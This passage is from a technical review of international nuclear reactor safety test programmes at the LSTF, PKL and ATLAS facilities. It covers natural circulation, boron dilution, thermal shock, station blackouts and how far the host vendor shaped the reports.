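In Test 6-2, JAEA released steam from only one of the two steam generators, cooling the primary side by 55 degrees an hour. The members had chosen this procedure after some discussion because it would unbalance the two loops and give code developers an unusual case to work on, so the test should not be read as a forecast for a real plant. When nitrogen entered a loop that was full of circulating water, the measured pressure rose and fluctuated for a time, and the codes failed to reproduce this behavior.

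Tests 5-1 and 5-2 were a cleaner way to study the effect of gas from the accumulators. Both simulated a 0.5 per cent break in the cold leg without high-pressure injection. In both, JAEA fully opened the steam generators' relief valves after ten minutes, and also opened the larger safety valves when the primary pressure had fallen to 20 bar. It kept the low-pressure pumps off throughout to observe natural circulation continuing at low pressure. Gas from the accumulators could enter the loops only in Test 5-2. JAEA used air instead of nitrogen so that an oxygen sensor could show where the gas had gone.

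In the test without gas, water and steam kept circulating in one of the loops until the pressure was far below 10 bar. With gas, the pressure fell more slowly, and the tubes of a single steam generator behaved in three different ways. Some carried a mixture of water and steam as before, some suddenly drained, probably because gas had collected in them, and some carried only water. The sensor measured 40 to 50 per cent air at the outlet of the steam generators once that side of the tubes had emptied, but almost none at the top of the vessel. The core stayed cool in both tests. So gas makes this way of cooling a reactor less effective but does not necessarily make it fail, at least when operators open the valves early and fully.

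In Test 5-1, one of the steam generators received only about half the planned auxiliary feedwater, and circulation in its loop stopped early. So the difference between the two tests in that loop can't be attributed to gas alone.

Codes had difficulty simulating flow in the steam generator tubes, even when analysts modelled the tubes in detail. Each of LSTF's steam generators has 141 tubes, in nine lengths. JAEA represented every length separately in its later RELAP5 calculations, but still could not reproduce how water flowed forwards in some tubes while it stood still or ran backwards in others. The NEA reports that codes generally overestimated the circulation, and that nobody had established why. One possible cause was that the codes treated the chamber below the tubes as a single well-mixed volume that feeds all of them alike.

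Test 3-2 showed a limit to natural circulation that was unrelated to gas. The control rods failed, and the core kept running at about 7.4 per cent of full power for more than seven hours. The relief valve on the primary side kept opening and closing, which held the pressure at around 160 bar but let a little water escape each time. Eventually some of the rods that heat the water began to overheat while the water level was still above the core, probably because at this power they boiled the water so violently that a film of steam cut them off from it. PKL tests had found that a core stays cool as long as water reaches its top. That finding therefore holds for a reactor that has shut down, but an analyst can't assume it for one that hasn't.

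### Cold water in a hot system

Emergency cooling water is roughly at room temperature, and the system it enters may be at nearly 300 °C. If the cold water runs down the inside of the reactor vessel in a stream, it chills the steel while the pressure is still high. This is called pressurised thermal shock, and it is a particular worry for old vessels. To see where the cold water goes, JAEA fitted 144 new thermocouples in the cold legs and in the downcomer, the ring-shaped gap just inside the vessel wall through which water flows down to the core. It also installed cameras to view the inside of the pipes.

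In Test 1-1, JAEA let water circulate steadily at 155 bar with the core at 2 per cent of full power. It then injected cold water into each cold leg for 80 seconds, at 0.3 and at 1.0 kilograms per second. It repeated the injections at about 67 bar with less water in the system, so that steam was present, and also injected water into one leg at 1.8 kilograms per second.

The cold water formed a layer along the bottom of the pipe in nearly every case. The layers were more pronounced in one cold leg than in the other because the two injection nozzles differ in shape and position. While water circulated and the downcomer was full to above the cold leg, the cold stream ran down the vessel wall, which is the worse path for thermal shock. When the level was below the cold leg, the stream ran down the inner side of the downcomer, away from the vessel wall. In Test 1-2, the transient with a real break,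 it also took the inner path once the flow in the loop had almost stopped.

Several members used programs like FLUENT to calculate such layers in detail. Their results were good near the vessel but poor near the injection nozzle, and they depended on which standard turbulence model the analyst chose. A Hungarian group ran eleven cases with three of these models and found that two gave too little mixing of the cold water and the third gave too much. The measurements were also imperfect, because the thin columns that held the thermocouples in the pipes probably stirred the water.

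When cold water meets steam in a pipe, the steam can condense so fast that water rushes into the empty space and strikes the pipe. Engineers had studied this water hammer mainly at low pressure, where a given mass of steam takes up more room and its collapse is more violent. For Test 2, JAEA attached a horizontal pipe about two metres long to LSTF and ran seven experiments at pressures up to about 70 bar. The average pressure pulse was strongest at a system pressure of around 10 bar, much as expected. Water hammer still occurred at 70 bar, where the average pulse was below 10 bar but single pulses exceeded 100 bar, so averages alone would not reveal the pulses that might damage a pipe.

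Test 6-3, which the members had requested to study large breaks, dealt with a gentler form of condensation. JAEA blew steam through another added pipe at 20 to 50 metres per second and sprayed in water at 37 °C. The temperature became almost uniform within 35 cm of the nozzle, and the amount of steam condensed rose in proportion to the amount of water until no steam was left. With the water flow that most of a plant's emergency pumps would supply, the spray could condense all the steam over much of the tested range. This suggests that the Japanese practice of ignoring condensation was pessimistic, though the test pipe was only about a seventh as wide as a real cold leg.

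### ROSA-2 and the breaks of middling size

The second project had six tests, mainly on two kinds of accident, intermediate breaks and ruptured steam generator tubes. The NEA describes these as issues that the first project had highlighted, which explains little because none of the first twelve tests covered either.

*Post-Test Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis of Two Intermediate LOCA Tests at the ROSA Facility* (Freixa, Kim and Manera, 2011), a paper from the Paul Scherrer Institut in Switzerland, gives a better explanation for the intermediate breaks. Studies of pipes had shown that a small pipe is more likely to break right through than a large one. A clean break in one of the pipes attached to the main coolant pipe, such as an emergency injection line, is therefore more plausible than the severed main coolant pipe that had dominated safety analysis since the 1970s. Most of these breaks are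 too big to count as small and too small to count as large. According to the paper, in 2005 the American regulator made intermediate breaks an accident that plants must be designed for. Few facilities had tested them, so nobody could be very sure how well the codes predicted them. By the time of the first project, LSTF itself had tested no break larger than 10 per cent.

A ruptured steam generator tube lets radioactive water from the primary side into the secondary side, where relief valves can release it outside the containment. LSTF had already simulated a rupture of this kind at the Mihama 2 plant for Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission.

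As in the first project, the members had some freedom to change the plan, and after discussion they redirected one of the six tests to a different target. The NEA does not name the redirected test, but it may plausibly have been the joint test with PKL on core exit temperatures.

OECD/NEA's *Final Integration Report of the Rig-of-Safety Assessment (ROSA-2) Project (2009-2012)* (2016) stresses that analysts who license plants with best-estimate codes have to quantify the remaining error. Freixa and colleagues did so for the two intermediate-break tests that JAEA ran in 2010. They used TRACE and a model of LSTF that they had built from JAEA's input files and already tried on Tests 6-1 and 6-2. They listed 17 uncertain quantities, such as the power after shutdown (plus or minus 8 per cent) and the amount of water in the accumulators (plus or minus 10 per cent). They then ran the calculation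 100 times for each test, giving every quantity a random value each time.

The number of runs comes from a statistical rule known as Wilks' formula. Suppose an analyst wants an upper bound on the peak temperature that covers 95 per cent of all possible outcomes. Each random run has a 5 per cent chance of landing above the true 95 per cent mark. The chance that at least two of 93 runs do so is

1 − 0.95⁹³ − 93 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹² ≈ 0.95.

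The second-highest result of 93 runs is therefore a safe upper bound with 95 per cent confidence. The rule holds for any number of uncertain quantities, which makes it practical for slow codes.

Most of the important measured values fell inside the calculated bands, and the calculations got the general course of both accidents right, but both versions of TRACE that the group tried had deficiencies that needed correcting. A measurement inside a band supports the calculation only if the band is reasonably narrow and the analyst has not widened it to fit. Freixa and colleagues took most of their ranges from BEMUSE, an earlier international comparison of such methods, so they had little room to widen them. The flow through the break was an exception. They did their calculations after the tests, and gave the flow's coefficient a range of 0.7 to 1.1 for one test and 0.8 to 1.2 for the other because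 they had started from different values. In the first ROSA project, this flow had been the most important quantity for calculating a loss-of-coolant accident correctly, and analysts had routinely adjusted it until it matched the measurements.

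## PKL in Germany: boron dilution and shutdown accidents at a reactor vendor's facility

The PKL projects began with a narrower question than ROSA did, which was whether a reactor that has survived a small break could then restart its own chain reaction. Four of the five PKL tests in SETH, the first joint project there, dealt with this danger. The fifth dealt with a loss of cooling during a shutdown.

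### How a small break separates boron from water

The boron dissolved in a reactor's cooling water absorbs neutrons, so the chain reaction may start again if water with too little of it enters the core. In the worst case, the power surges. Framatome ANP's *Final Report of the PKL Experimental Program within the OECD/SETH Project* (2004) explains how a small break can produce such water inside the plant:

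1. At high pressure, the break loses more water than the emergency pumps supply, until the water stops circulating and steam has to carry the heat to the steam generators.
2. Nearly all the boron stays behind in the boiling core, so the steam condenses into water with almost none.
3. Some of the condensed water runs back to the core through the hot leg. The rest runs down the far side of the tubes into the loop seal, a U-shaped pipe between the steam generator and the pump, and pushes the borated water out.
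4. As the pressure falls, the leak slows and the pumps refill the system.
5. Circulation restarts and carries this slug of diluted water towards the reactor vessel.

So the process that keeps the core cool after a small break also creates the hazard. Its severity depends on the size of the slugs, how much they mix on the way, how fast they travel and whether slugs from several loops arrive together. It also depends on mixing inside the reactor vessel, which PKL cannot reproduce because its downcomer is ring-shaped only at the top and continues as two pipes.

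The PKL team used real boric acid in the facility, after checking that it would not damage the materials or the instruments. Most earlier experiments elsewhere had used salt or a temperature difference to mark the diluted water. The team mounted a neutron source on one side of a pipe and two counters on the other to measure the boron continuously. The more boron the water contains, the fewer neutrons reach the counters. The measurement is an average across the pipe, so it cannot show whether diluted water is flowing in a separate layer.

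### Four tests with deliberately unfavourable conditions

Because of PKL's pressure limit, the team had to make most of the diluted water before each test, at about 40 bar, and could choose how much to make. In Tests E1.1 and E2.1, the team fed all four loops equally to give the slugs the best chance of arriving together. A real plant with all four pumps running would produce hardly any slugs, because the cold water would absorb most of the heat that makes steam.

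In Tests E2.2 and E2.3, only two of the four pumps worked, and the team tried to combine large slugs with poor mixing. For E2.2, it prepared about 800 kg of condensed water, although a RELAP calculation had predicted only 240 kg at PKL's scale (35 tonnes in the plant).

The emergency water contained about 2,200 parts per million (ppm) of boron. Break sizes in the table are those of the full-size plant.

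| Test | Break | Emergency water enters | Restart of circulation | Lowest boron at the vessel inlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1.1 | 40 cm², hot leg | all four cold legs | at different times, with slow flow | 200–250 ppm below the emergency water |
| E2.1 | 40 cm², hot leg | all four hot legs | after the pumps stopped: first the broken loop, then the other three 110 seconds later | about 1,700 ppm |
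| E2.2 | 32 cm², cold leg | two cold legs | first in the two loops without emergency water, 160 seconds apart | 350 ± 100 ppm |
| E2.3 | 50 cm², hot leg | two hot legs | at different times in the two loops without emergency water | not reported separately; slugs of 50–400 ppm in the loop seals |

(For E2.1, Framatome ANP also gives the minimum as 350 ppm below the emergency water, which would be 1,850 ppm. The 350 ppm probably refers to the drop from 2,050 ppm, the level just before circulation restarted.)

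E2.2 was the worrying case because the boron concentration at the vessel inlet, in each of the two loops without emergency water, stayed below 1,000 ppm for about a minute and below 500 ppm for about half a minute. In total, 88 kg of water with 1,000 ppm or less reached the vessel, including 37 kg with 500 ppm or less. Multiplying by PKL's scale factor of 145 gives roughly 13 and 5 tonnes for a full-size plant.

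Even so, the slugs were much smaller than the codes had predicted. Once the water in the chamber below the outlet end of the steam generator tubes reached them, more borated water began to cross over from the inlet side. After that, further condensation did not enlarge the slug, which could fill only the loop seal and part of the chamber above. None of the codes the members applied to these tests could model this crossing.

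Circulation never restarted in all the loops at once, even with conditions as equal as the team could make them. When one loop restarts, the cold water it brings into the core weakens the force that would start the others. The tubes within a single steam generator also started at different times, and in E1.1 water moved back and forth in some of them first. All this helped mix the diluted water with the rest. In E1.1, the slugs also moved slowly past the points where emergency water entered the cold legs, and the mixing there removed most of the remaining difference in boron concentration.

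### From the vessel inlet to a real core

A slug measured at 350 ppm at the vessel inlet can have a different concentration when it reaches the core, because it must first pass through the downcomer and the space below the core. Framatome ANP also warns that the lowest concentration and the exact strength and order of the circulation restarts cannot be applied directly to a power plant. A system code would normally be used to make that transfer. At a workshop in Barcelona in September 2003, however, most members had trouble calculating when and in which order circulation would restart, which compromised the rest of their calculations. Some also calculated whether the chain reaction would return, but plants could not readily use the results.

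Three-dimensional calculations also indicated that the warm slug might pass through the cold leg without mixing with the cold emergency water, then rise to the top of the downcomer while the cold water sank. The neutron instruments could not have detected either effect.

The tests therefore supported general conclusions rather than numbers for a specific plant. Slugs have a limited size, the pronounced ones come from loops without emergency water, and they tend to arrive one after another. Framatome ANP concluded that conditions were more favourable than the worst-case assumptions analysts had needed until then. That conclusion seems fair, but it doesn't show that the chain reaction cannot restart.

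The SETH report had asked for tests under the conditions of other plants and for a systematic study of how water crosses over in the steam generators. PKL-1 did some of this work. In Test F1.2, the team held the facility steady with different amounts of water to see how dilution depended on the amount. Test F1.1 simulated a small break in the cold leg without accumulators or low-pressure pumps. A group at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya calculated both tests afterwards with RELAP5. In its report, published by the NRC, the group states that it correctly reproduced the end of circulation and the formation of slugs. These are easier to calculate than the restart of circulation, which most members in SETH had failed to reproduce.

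NEA's *Solving Thermal Hydraulic Safety Issues for Current and New Pressurised Water Reactor* (2018), the final report on PKL-2, states that all questions of interest about how the system behaves in this accident had been answered by the end of PKL-1. PKL-2, PKL-3 and PKL-4 had no further tests devoted to boron dilution after a small break.

### Losing the cooling during a shutdown

Before refuelling, operators cool the plant to about 60 °C and lower the water level until the loops are three-quarters full, with nitrogen above. A separate pumped system removes the decay heat. Risk studies had found that accidents in this state add far more to the likelihood of core damage than engineers had expected.

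In Test E3.1, the PKL team switched this system off with the reactor circuit still closed. One steam generator, held at 2 bar on its secondary side, was ready to remove the heat instead. The core began to boil after about 12 minutes. Cold water and nitrogen blocked the steam generator tubes, so the pressure rose until water spilled over the bends of the shortest tubes. The pressure then settled at around 5 bar, and the steam generator removed the heat.

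The spilled water was condensed steam with almost no boron, however, so the boron on the cold side slowly declined. About nine hours after the failure, the team let the accumulators inject their water, which pushed diluted water from the downcomer into the core. An early injection would have avoided much of the dilution, but Framatome ANP did not want to recommend one before further studies. It also pointed out that the rise in pressure from an injection could cause a leak by breaking the temporary seals that close off the loops during maintenance.

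The PKL-1 tests showed that dilution depends on how water moves through the steam generator tubes. Condensed water dilutes the cold side when it spills over intermittently, with the pressure at 4 to 5 bar. If cold water plugs all the tubes, the pressure climbs higher, but nothing crosses over and the cold side is not diluted. If water flows continuously through some tubes, it carries boron with it, which also prevents dilution. The outcome depends largely on the amount of water in the system. The temperature of the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the primary pressure, also matters because a hot pressuriser takes in less water than a cold one and leaves more for the steam generators.

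At the end of PKL-1, nobody understood the transitions between these patterns in detail, so PKL-2 began by testing them. In the G1 tests, the team changed the amount of water in steps and let the system settle after each one. It used one or two loops, closed off the rest and switched off auxiliary heaters, so that analysts would know where all the heat came from. With more water, the pressure had to rise higher before the system stabilised. NRC (2022) published the Universitat Politècnica de València's TRACE calculation of two of these tests more than a decade after PKL ran them.

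PKL-3 returned to the accident with the reactor circuit open, and PKL-4 included another test on boron dilution during a shutdown.

### Too much boron in the core

After a large break in the cold leg, boron can instead become too concentrated. If emergency water enters only through the cold legs, the core may go on boiling for hours. The steam leaves the boron behind, and the concentration can rise to about 66,000 ppm, the solubility limit at the pressure and temperature assumed for this stage. Crystals may then coat the fuel rods and hinder cooling.

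How soon the boron concentration reaches the limit depends on how much water the boron mixes with. Safety analysts feared that resistance to flow in the loops would hold back the steam, so that pressure would build up above the core and push the water level down. The boron would then collect in only a small volume of water, and its concentration could pass the limit within four hours of shutdown.

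The PKL team tried to create these conditions in Test G5.1 of PKL-2 and failed. It closed the bypasses in the vessel and injected emergency water straight into the loop seals to block them, but the water level still rose well above the core. The members' review group concluded that PKL in its existing form could not reproduce the scenario, and suggested a modification to greatly increase the resistance in the loops.

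The team later fitted valves in all four loop seals. In their 2015 conference paper, *Conclusions on Boron Precipitation Following a Large Break Loss of Coolant Accident*, Umminger, Schoen and Schollenberger report that the loops' resistance had to increase about tenfold before the feared scenario appeared. Without the valves, boron spread through the core, the space beneath it, the hot legs and the inlet chambers of the steam generators, and would have taken about six hours to reach the limit. By then, decay heat has fallen below 1 per cent of full power, and operators can safely send some of the emergency water through the hot legs, which flushes the concentrated water out through the break.

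The tenfold figure is useful because the owner of another type of plant can consider whether anything could plausibly raise the resistance in its loops that much. The six-hour figure applies to German KONVOI plants, which PKL resembles. PKL-4 included one more test on the subject, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists as "concluding".

### How the list of tests changed

The table is compiled from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's list of topics and the final report on PKL-2.

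| Project | Subjects carried over | Subjects added |
|---|---|---|
| PKL-1 | boron dilution after small breaks; loss of cooling in a shutdown | – |
| PKL-2 | heat transfer in the steam generators during a shutdown | cooling a plant with two steam generators dry; broken steam line; rapid cooling with little water in the system; boron precipitation; steam bubble at the top of the vessel; small break with late action by operators |
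| PKL-3 | loss of cooling in a shutdown; boron precipitation; cooling with steam generators dry | station blackout and LOCAs with very late action by operators |
| PKL-4 | boron dilution in a shutdown; boron precipitation; steam bubble at the top of the vessel | large-break phenomena; small break with nitrogen; intermediate break; cooling after a long loss of power; ruptured tubes in several steam generators |

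The projects usually returned to a subject because a test had settled one question but raised another. In Test G2.1, for example, two steam generators had boiled dry and the team cooled the plant through the other two. Cooling in steps of 20, 30 and 40 degrees, with pauses between them, kept water circulating in all four loops. The review group accepted the result but noted that most plants could not adopt this procedure directly and that some accidents leave no time for pauses. PKL-3 studied the subject again.

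Some of the PKL work concerned new reactor designs. The agency describes one PKL-2 test, G4.1, as an accident for a new design concept. The system held only about 40 per cent of its water, and the team cooled the secondary side by as much as 470 degrees an hour. The primary pressure fell with the secondary pressure, and the core stayed cool. Test G7.1, which PKL shared with LSTF, started at pressures similar to those in an EPR (European Pressurised Reactor) after its first stage of cooling. During PKL-4, Framatome rebuilt the space above PKL's core to resemble that of an EPR.

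ETHARINUS followed in 2020. Its Test J1.1 simulated a 1.9 per cent break at the top of the reactor vessel, the accident in which the core exit thermocouples had responded late at LSTF.

### Smaller facilities for what PKL could not do

ROCOM, at the Helmholtz-Zentrum Dresden-Rossendorf, is an acrylic glass model of a German reactor vessel, built at one-fifth of the original's length, width and height. Grids of fine wires measure the water's electrical conductivity at many points, including the entrance to every fuel element, so researchers can follow a marked slug of water through the vessel.

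PKL and ROCOM were each used to test part of a steam line break. When a steam line breaks, the water in its steam generator boils away quickly and chills the water in the attached primary loop. Cold water slows neutrons more effectively than hot water, so it can restart the chain reaction, and it can also put the vessel wall under stress. *Experiments on Main Steam Line Break in the Test Facilities* (Umminger, Dennhardt and Kliem, 2011) describes how tests at PKL provided the temperatures and flows at the vessel inlet, where the water was coldest about ten minutes after the break. The Dresden team then recreated that moment at ROCOM with room-temperature water, using a heavier sugar solution to represent the cold water.

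For the slug to sink as it would in a reactor, the balance between its momentum and its weight has to stay the same. The researchers express this balance by the Froude number, which depends on

ρw² / (Δρ g L),

where ρ is the density of the water, w its speed, Δρ the difference in density, g the acceleration due to gravity and L a characteristic length. If the densities are the same as in the reactor and L is one-fifth as large, w² has to be one-fifth as large too. The water therefore flows √5, or about 2.2, times more slowly.

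The Dresden team ran the experiment five times to average out random fluctuations. According to the NEA, the cold water mixed well in the downcomer and did not reach the core as a separate cold sector.

PMK in Budapest models a different type of reactor, the Soviet-designed Paks power station in Hungary, whose steam generators lie on their sides and also remove the decay heat during a shutdown. PMK is tiny, with a volume scale of 1 to 2,070, 19 heater rods and a single loop, but unlike PKL it can run at full reactor pressure. For PKL-2, the Hungarian team lowered the water level until circulation faltered and then refilled the system. The review group concluded that operators at such a plant should close all vents before refilling and release trapped air only after circulation has resumed.

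PWR PACTEL at LUT University in Lappeenranta, Finland, joined later. The members of PKL-3 considered complementary tests there, and PKL-4 included some.

### A reactor vendor as host

PKL's owner sells reactors and services to plant operators, so it has a commercial interest in the tests it runs for those operators' regulators.

The company had most influence at the start. The first of SETH's five PKL tests dates from December 2000, four months before the project began. The detailed report on test E1.1 is in German, and the other four are in English. The company had evidently begun the series as a national programme and then offered it to the members. According to Framatome ANP, the host country customarily pays half the cost of an OECD project. For PKL-1, the NEA names the German backers as the German power companies, the safety organisation GRS and AREVA NP itself. Later projects examined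 conditions in the EPR, a reactor the company was selling.

The company's staff also set up the tests, calculated them in advance and wrote most of the reports, so their views could affect how readers understand the results. The PKL-2 report lists "the demonstration of safety margins available in the plants" among its general objectives, which comes close to assuming that the margins exist. The SETH report argues in its outlook that better codes would often allow plants to drop excessive safety margins from their procedures. This may be right, but the change would also suit the company's customers.

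Other evidence counts against a simple bias toward the company. In E2.2, the team used more than three times as much diluted water as the calculation had predicted, and it published the resulting boron concentration of 350 ppm. In the second part of the steam line test, it injected cold water at high pressure, which Umminger and colleagues say is irrelevant to German plants but relevant to a few abroad. The tests for Soviet-designed reactors did not serve the company's own designs either.

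The members had three main safeguards. They received the measurements as well as the host's summary, the participants in SETH included regulators from Finland, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, and members made their own calculations with RELAP, ATHLET and CATHARE. The calculations showed that the codes could not yet reproduce the tests, which was inconvenient for anyone who hoped to relax plant procedures.

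The third safeguard was that members helped interpret the results. In the SETH report, Andrea Bucalossi of AVN in Belgium contributed heavily to the chapter on what the tests mean for power plants. That chapter is more cautious than the outlook. According to it, nobody could use the codes to justify changes to plant procedures, because the codes had not reproduced the tests satisfactorily. The final report on PKL-1 names Bucalossi as a co-author, along with Francesco D'Auria of the University of Pisa and others from outside the company. For PKL-2, the review group drew its own conclusions on each test.

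These safeguards apply better to the interpretation of a test than to its choice or design. A regulator with the raw data can dispute what a temperature curve means, but the data cannot include measurements from instruments the host never installed or results from tests nobody proposed. Members could influence the choice of tests and instruments through the review group, but they depended on the host's knowledge of what the facility could do.

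The final reports on SETH and PKL-2 both state that their authors are responsible for the content. The people who prepared, reviewed and released the PKL-2 report all worked for the company, although others contributed to the chapter on interpretation. Umminger and colleagues thank the PKL-3 Management Board for agreeing to the publication of their paper on boron precipitation. That agreement does not mean that the regulators on the board endorsed the conclusion about six hours.

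## ATLAS in Korea: tests chosen after the Fukushima accident

On 13 and 14 June 2013, more than 30 experts from 13 countries met at Lappeenranta University of Technology in Finland to discuss a Korean proposal for joint tests at ATLAS. They supported it unanimously and asked the NEA's secretariat to prepare a project agreement with KAERI, the Korean institute that runs the facility, and to revise the technical content in line with their comments. The summary report on the first ATLAS project (NEA, 2018) describes the meeting but not the experts' comments.

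The experts were commenting on an existing plan, which the CSNI had endorsed in December 2012. *An OECD-ATLAS Project for Thermal-Hydraulic Safety Improvement after the Fukushima Accident* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2013) explains KAERI's choice of accidents. KAERI had run ATLAS since 2007, mainly to study design-basis accidents, which a plant must be built to withstand. In March 2011, a tsunami knocked out the power supplies at Fukushima Daiichi and three reactor cores melted. After the accident, KAERI wanted to test "design extension conditions", accidents that are more severe than the design basis or involve additional failures. One example is a station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant.

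In October 2013, KAERI's provisional list still had ten tests. It ran eight.

| Topic | Provisional list, October 2013 | Tests run, 2014–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| A1: long station blackout | cooling through one steam generator, with feedwater or a passive system | A1.1 and A1.2 |
| A2: small break during a station blackout | leaking pump seals; ruptured steam generator tubes | A2.1 and A2.2 |
| A3: total loss of feedwater | one further failure, perhaps of the control rods | A3.1, with reduced injection and pressure relief |
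| A4: intermediate break | surge line and cold leg | A4.1, cold leg only |
| A5: open | repeats of tests from LSTF or PKL | A5.1 and A5.2, both from LSTF |

The surge line connects the pressuriser to a hot leg. KAERI simulated a break there in the second project, so the members seem to have postponed that test rather than rejected it. Test A4.1 also repeated an accident simulated at LSTF, so three of the eight tests compared the Korean facility with the Japanese one.

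The NEA's summary report counts 27 organisations from 16 countries in this project, but its project page lists only 15 countries. The page omits Italy, which contributed by coordinating a comparison of codes. For ATLAS-2, it also omits Japan, which contributed data from LSTF. The page probably lists only the countries that paid.

### Two station blackouts

Before the main tests, KAERI let water circulate naturally through ATLAS at 5.4 and 2.3 per cent of full power. The flow was within the range measured in real pressurised water reactors, even though ATLAS is half as tall as its reference plant. KAERI also ran preliminary versions of each test to confirm that it could repeat the result.

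In a station blackout, the main pumps stop and the water in the steam generators boils away through the safety valves. Once the steam generators are dry, nothing removes the decay heat. Pressure in the primary side rises until a relief valve on the pressuriser opens, and each time it opens the reactor loses more water. Tests A1.1 and A1.2 simulated this accident with cooling for only one of the two steam generators.

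| | A1.1 | A1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Means of cooling | ordinary auxiliary feedwater | passive auxiliary feedwater system |
| Cooling began when | the heater rods reached 450 °C | the water level in the steam generator had fallen to 25% of its measuring range |
| State of the core | partly uncovered, rods heating up | no heat-up |
| Afterwards | the system cooled, unevenly between the loops | pressure and temperature fell steadily, also unevenly |

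The passive system has no pump. Steam from the steam generator flows into nearly horizontal tubes at the bottom of a large pool, condenses there and returns to the generator as water. The system worked throughout Test A1.2 without the unstable flow that can occur in such systems.

The comparison between A1.1 and A1.2 mainly shows the benefit of early cooling. KAERI deliberately withheld ordinary feedwater in A1.1 until the core was already heating up, but started the passive system in A1.2 much earlier. The tests therefore don't show that passive cooling protects the core better than ordinary feedwater, which might also have prevented the heat-up if it had started at the same point.

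Test A1.1 also leaves out the possibility that operators would not know the fuel had reached 450 °C. KAERI used the temperature of the heater rods as its signal, but operators would have to rely on the core exit thermocouples, which had responded late in Test 6-1 at LSTF.

The members found that their codes predicted sharper layers of warm and cool water in the passive system's pool than KAERI measured, although the difference had little effect on the main results. They also found that their calculations had to account carefully for heat escaping into the room. A small facility has more surface for each litre of water than a power plant, so it loses proportionally more heat. Over a long blackout, this heat loss helps to cool the system, so the accident can look milder in the test than it would be in a plant.

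### Leaks during a blackout

The A2 tests added a leak to the blackout. In Test A2.1, the leak came from failed seals on two reactor coolant pumps. To make cooling harder, KAERI started the passive system only when the water level in its steam generator had fallen to 10 per cent, instead of 25. The tubes of the other steam generator emptied first, and circulation in that loop stopped. The remaining loop cooled the system until its tubes had also lost too much water. The passive system removes heat but cannot replace leaked water, so a plant with a persistent leak also needs a way to refill the core.

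In Test A2.2, KAERI simulated the rupture of one steam generator tube after the water level had dropped below the top of the core. The hole was too small to bring down the primary pressure. KAERI again waited until the rods reached 450 °C before sending feedwater to the intact steam generator. The feedwater still cooled the system. The NEA concluded from the two leak tests that getting feedwater into the steam generators, by active or passive means, is the most important step in removing the decay heat.

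### Fifteen minutes' delay after a loss of feedwater

A total loss of feedwater also dries out the steam generators, but the plant still has electricity for its emergency pumps. Operators can then cool the core by "feed and bleed". They hold open the relief valve on the pressuriser to let out steam and water, which lowers the pressure enough for the emergency pumps to inject cold water. The American risk study WASH-1400 had identified total loss of feedwater as a major contributor to the risk of severe core damage.

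For Test A3.1, KAERI pessimistically assumed that the relief valve opened only halfway, that two of the four emergency pumps had failed, and that the operators waited 15 minutes after the valve first opened before they held it open. In ATLAS the delay lasted 637 seconds, because accidents run faster in a half-height facility.

The relief valve first opened at about 170 bar, after both steam generators had dried out. Once KAERI held it open, the pressure fell to about 125 bar and the pumps started. The water level in the core dropped but stayed above the top of the heated section, so the rods did not heat up. The system eventually reached the conditions at which a plant's normal shutdown cooling can take over.

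Operators would have had more than 15 minutes in total, because the delay is measured from the opening of the valve, not from the loss of feedwater. The test shows that this delay was acceptable even with half the relief capacity and half the pumps. KAERI did not extend the delay to the point where cooling failed, so a regulator cannot learn from this result how much longer operators could safely wait.

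### ATLAS-2: refilling the core without pumps

KAERI proposed a second project while the first was still running. The proposal went to a CSNI working group in September 2016 and to the committee itself that December, according to *Major Outcomes of the Second Phase of OECD-ATLAS International Joint Project* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2020). The pandemic delayed the end of the second project from September to December 2020. The results in the table come from the NEA's summary report (2022), and the pipe sizes are for the full-size plant.

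| Test | Accident | What happened in the core |
|---|---|---|
| B1.1 | 2-inch break in a cold leg, no emergency pumps, passive feedwater | rods reached 450 °C, then cooled |
| B2.1 | station blackout, with hybrid injection tanks | cooled while the tanks supplied water |
| B2.2 | 2-inch break in a cold leg, with passive emergency core cooling | cooled, then heated up again when the tanks stopped |
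| B3.1 | 10-inch break in the surge line | no heat-up |
| B3.2 | 8.5-inch break in an emergency injection line | heated up, then cooled |
| B4.1 | broken steam line and five ruptured steam generator tubes | system cooled successfully |
| B4.2 | loss of cooling during a shutdown, with the reactor circuit open | top uncovered, rods passed 500 °C before the pumps started |
| B5.1 | 1% break at the top of the vessel, repeated from LSTF | cooled after manual injection |

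The B2 tests examined how to replace lost water without pumps, which passive feedwater cannot do. Ordinary accumulators inject water only after the reactor's pressure has fallen a long way. In Test B2.1, a pipe from the pressuriser raises a hybrid tank to the same pressure as the reactor, so water can run down into the vessel by gravity.

The passive emergency core cooling in Test B2.2 works in a similar way, with a connection to a cold leg, but it performed less well. KAERI opened two high-pressure tanks when the reactor's pressure fell below 100 bar, and at first little of their water got in. Effective injection began only after two further valves had opened to lower the pressure, when the rods were already at about 380 and 410 °C. After the tanks stopped injecting, the rods heated up again to more than 450 °C and KAERI ended the test. KAERI had left out the system's long-term water supply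 to keep the test simple. The NEA's summary calls passive refilling "very effective", but Test B2.2 supports this only for the period when the tanks were supplying water.

The summary of Test B1.1 is also too favourable. According to the summary, the core cooled after the passive feedwater system had operated. According to the detailed account, KAERI also fully opened a relief valve on the other steam generator when the rods reached 450 °C. The rods cooled after both measures, so the test does not show that passive feedwater alone would have been enough.

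In the smaller of the two intermediate breaks, steam trapped above the core pushed the water level down and caused a heat-up. The core cooled only after the steam had cleared a path through a loop seal and the upper part of the downcomer to the break. The larger break, in the surge line, caused no heat-up, even when KAERI left out one of the four injection tanks. The size of a break is therefore a poor guide to its severity unless an analyst also considers its location.

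Test B4.2 covered a subject from PKL-4's reserve list. One injection tank helped to refill the core, but water soon stopped flowing from it because its pressure was too close to the reactor's. After that, only the emergency pumps could lower the temperature.

### ATLAS-3 and a model of the containment

In 2019, KAERI built a model of the containment, called CUBE (Containment Utility for Best-Estimate Evaluation), and connected it to ATLAS. Steam from a broken pipe can now flow into CUBE, a vessel with internal walls and a spray at the top, instead of leaving the facility. This matters because the containment is the last barrier against a radioactive release, and its pressure depends on how the reactor empties.

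The third project began in January 2021. *Program and Test Description of the Third Phase of OECD/NEA ATLAS International* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes its programme, as do the slides that Kang and colleagues presented with the paper.

| Test | Plan in 2021 |
|---|---|
| C1.1 | broken steam line, with CUBE |
| C1.2 | 16.4% break in a cold leg, with CUBE |
| C2.1 | 2-inch breaks at the top and bottom of the vessel together, with passive emergency core cooling |
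| C2.2 | 13% break in a cold leg, with passive emergency core cooling |
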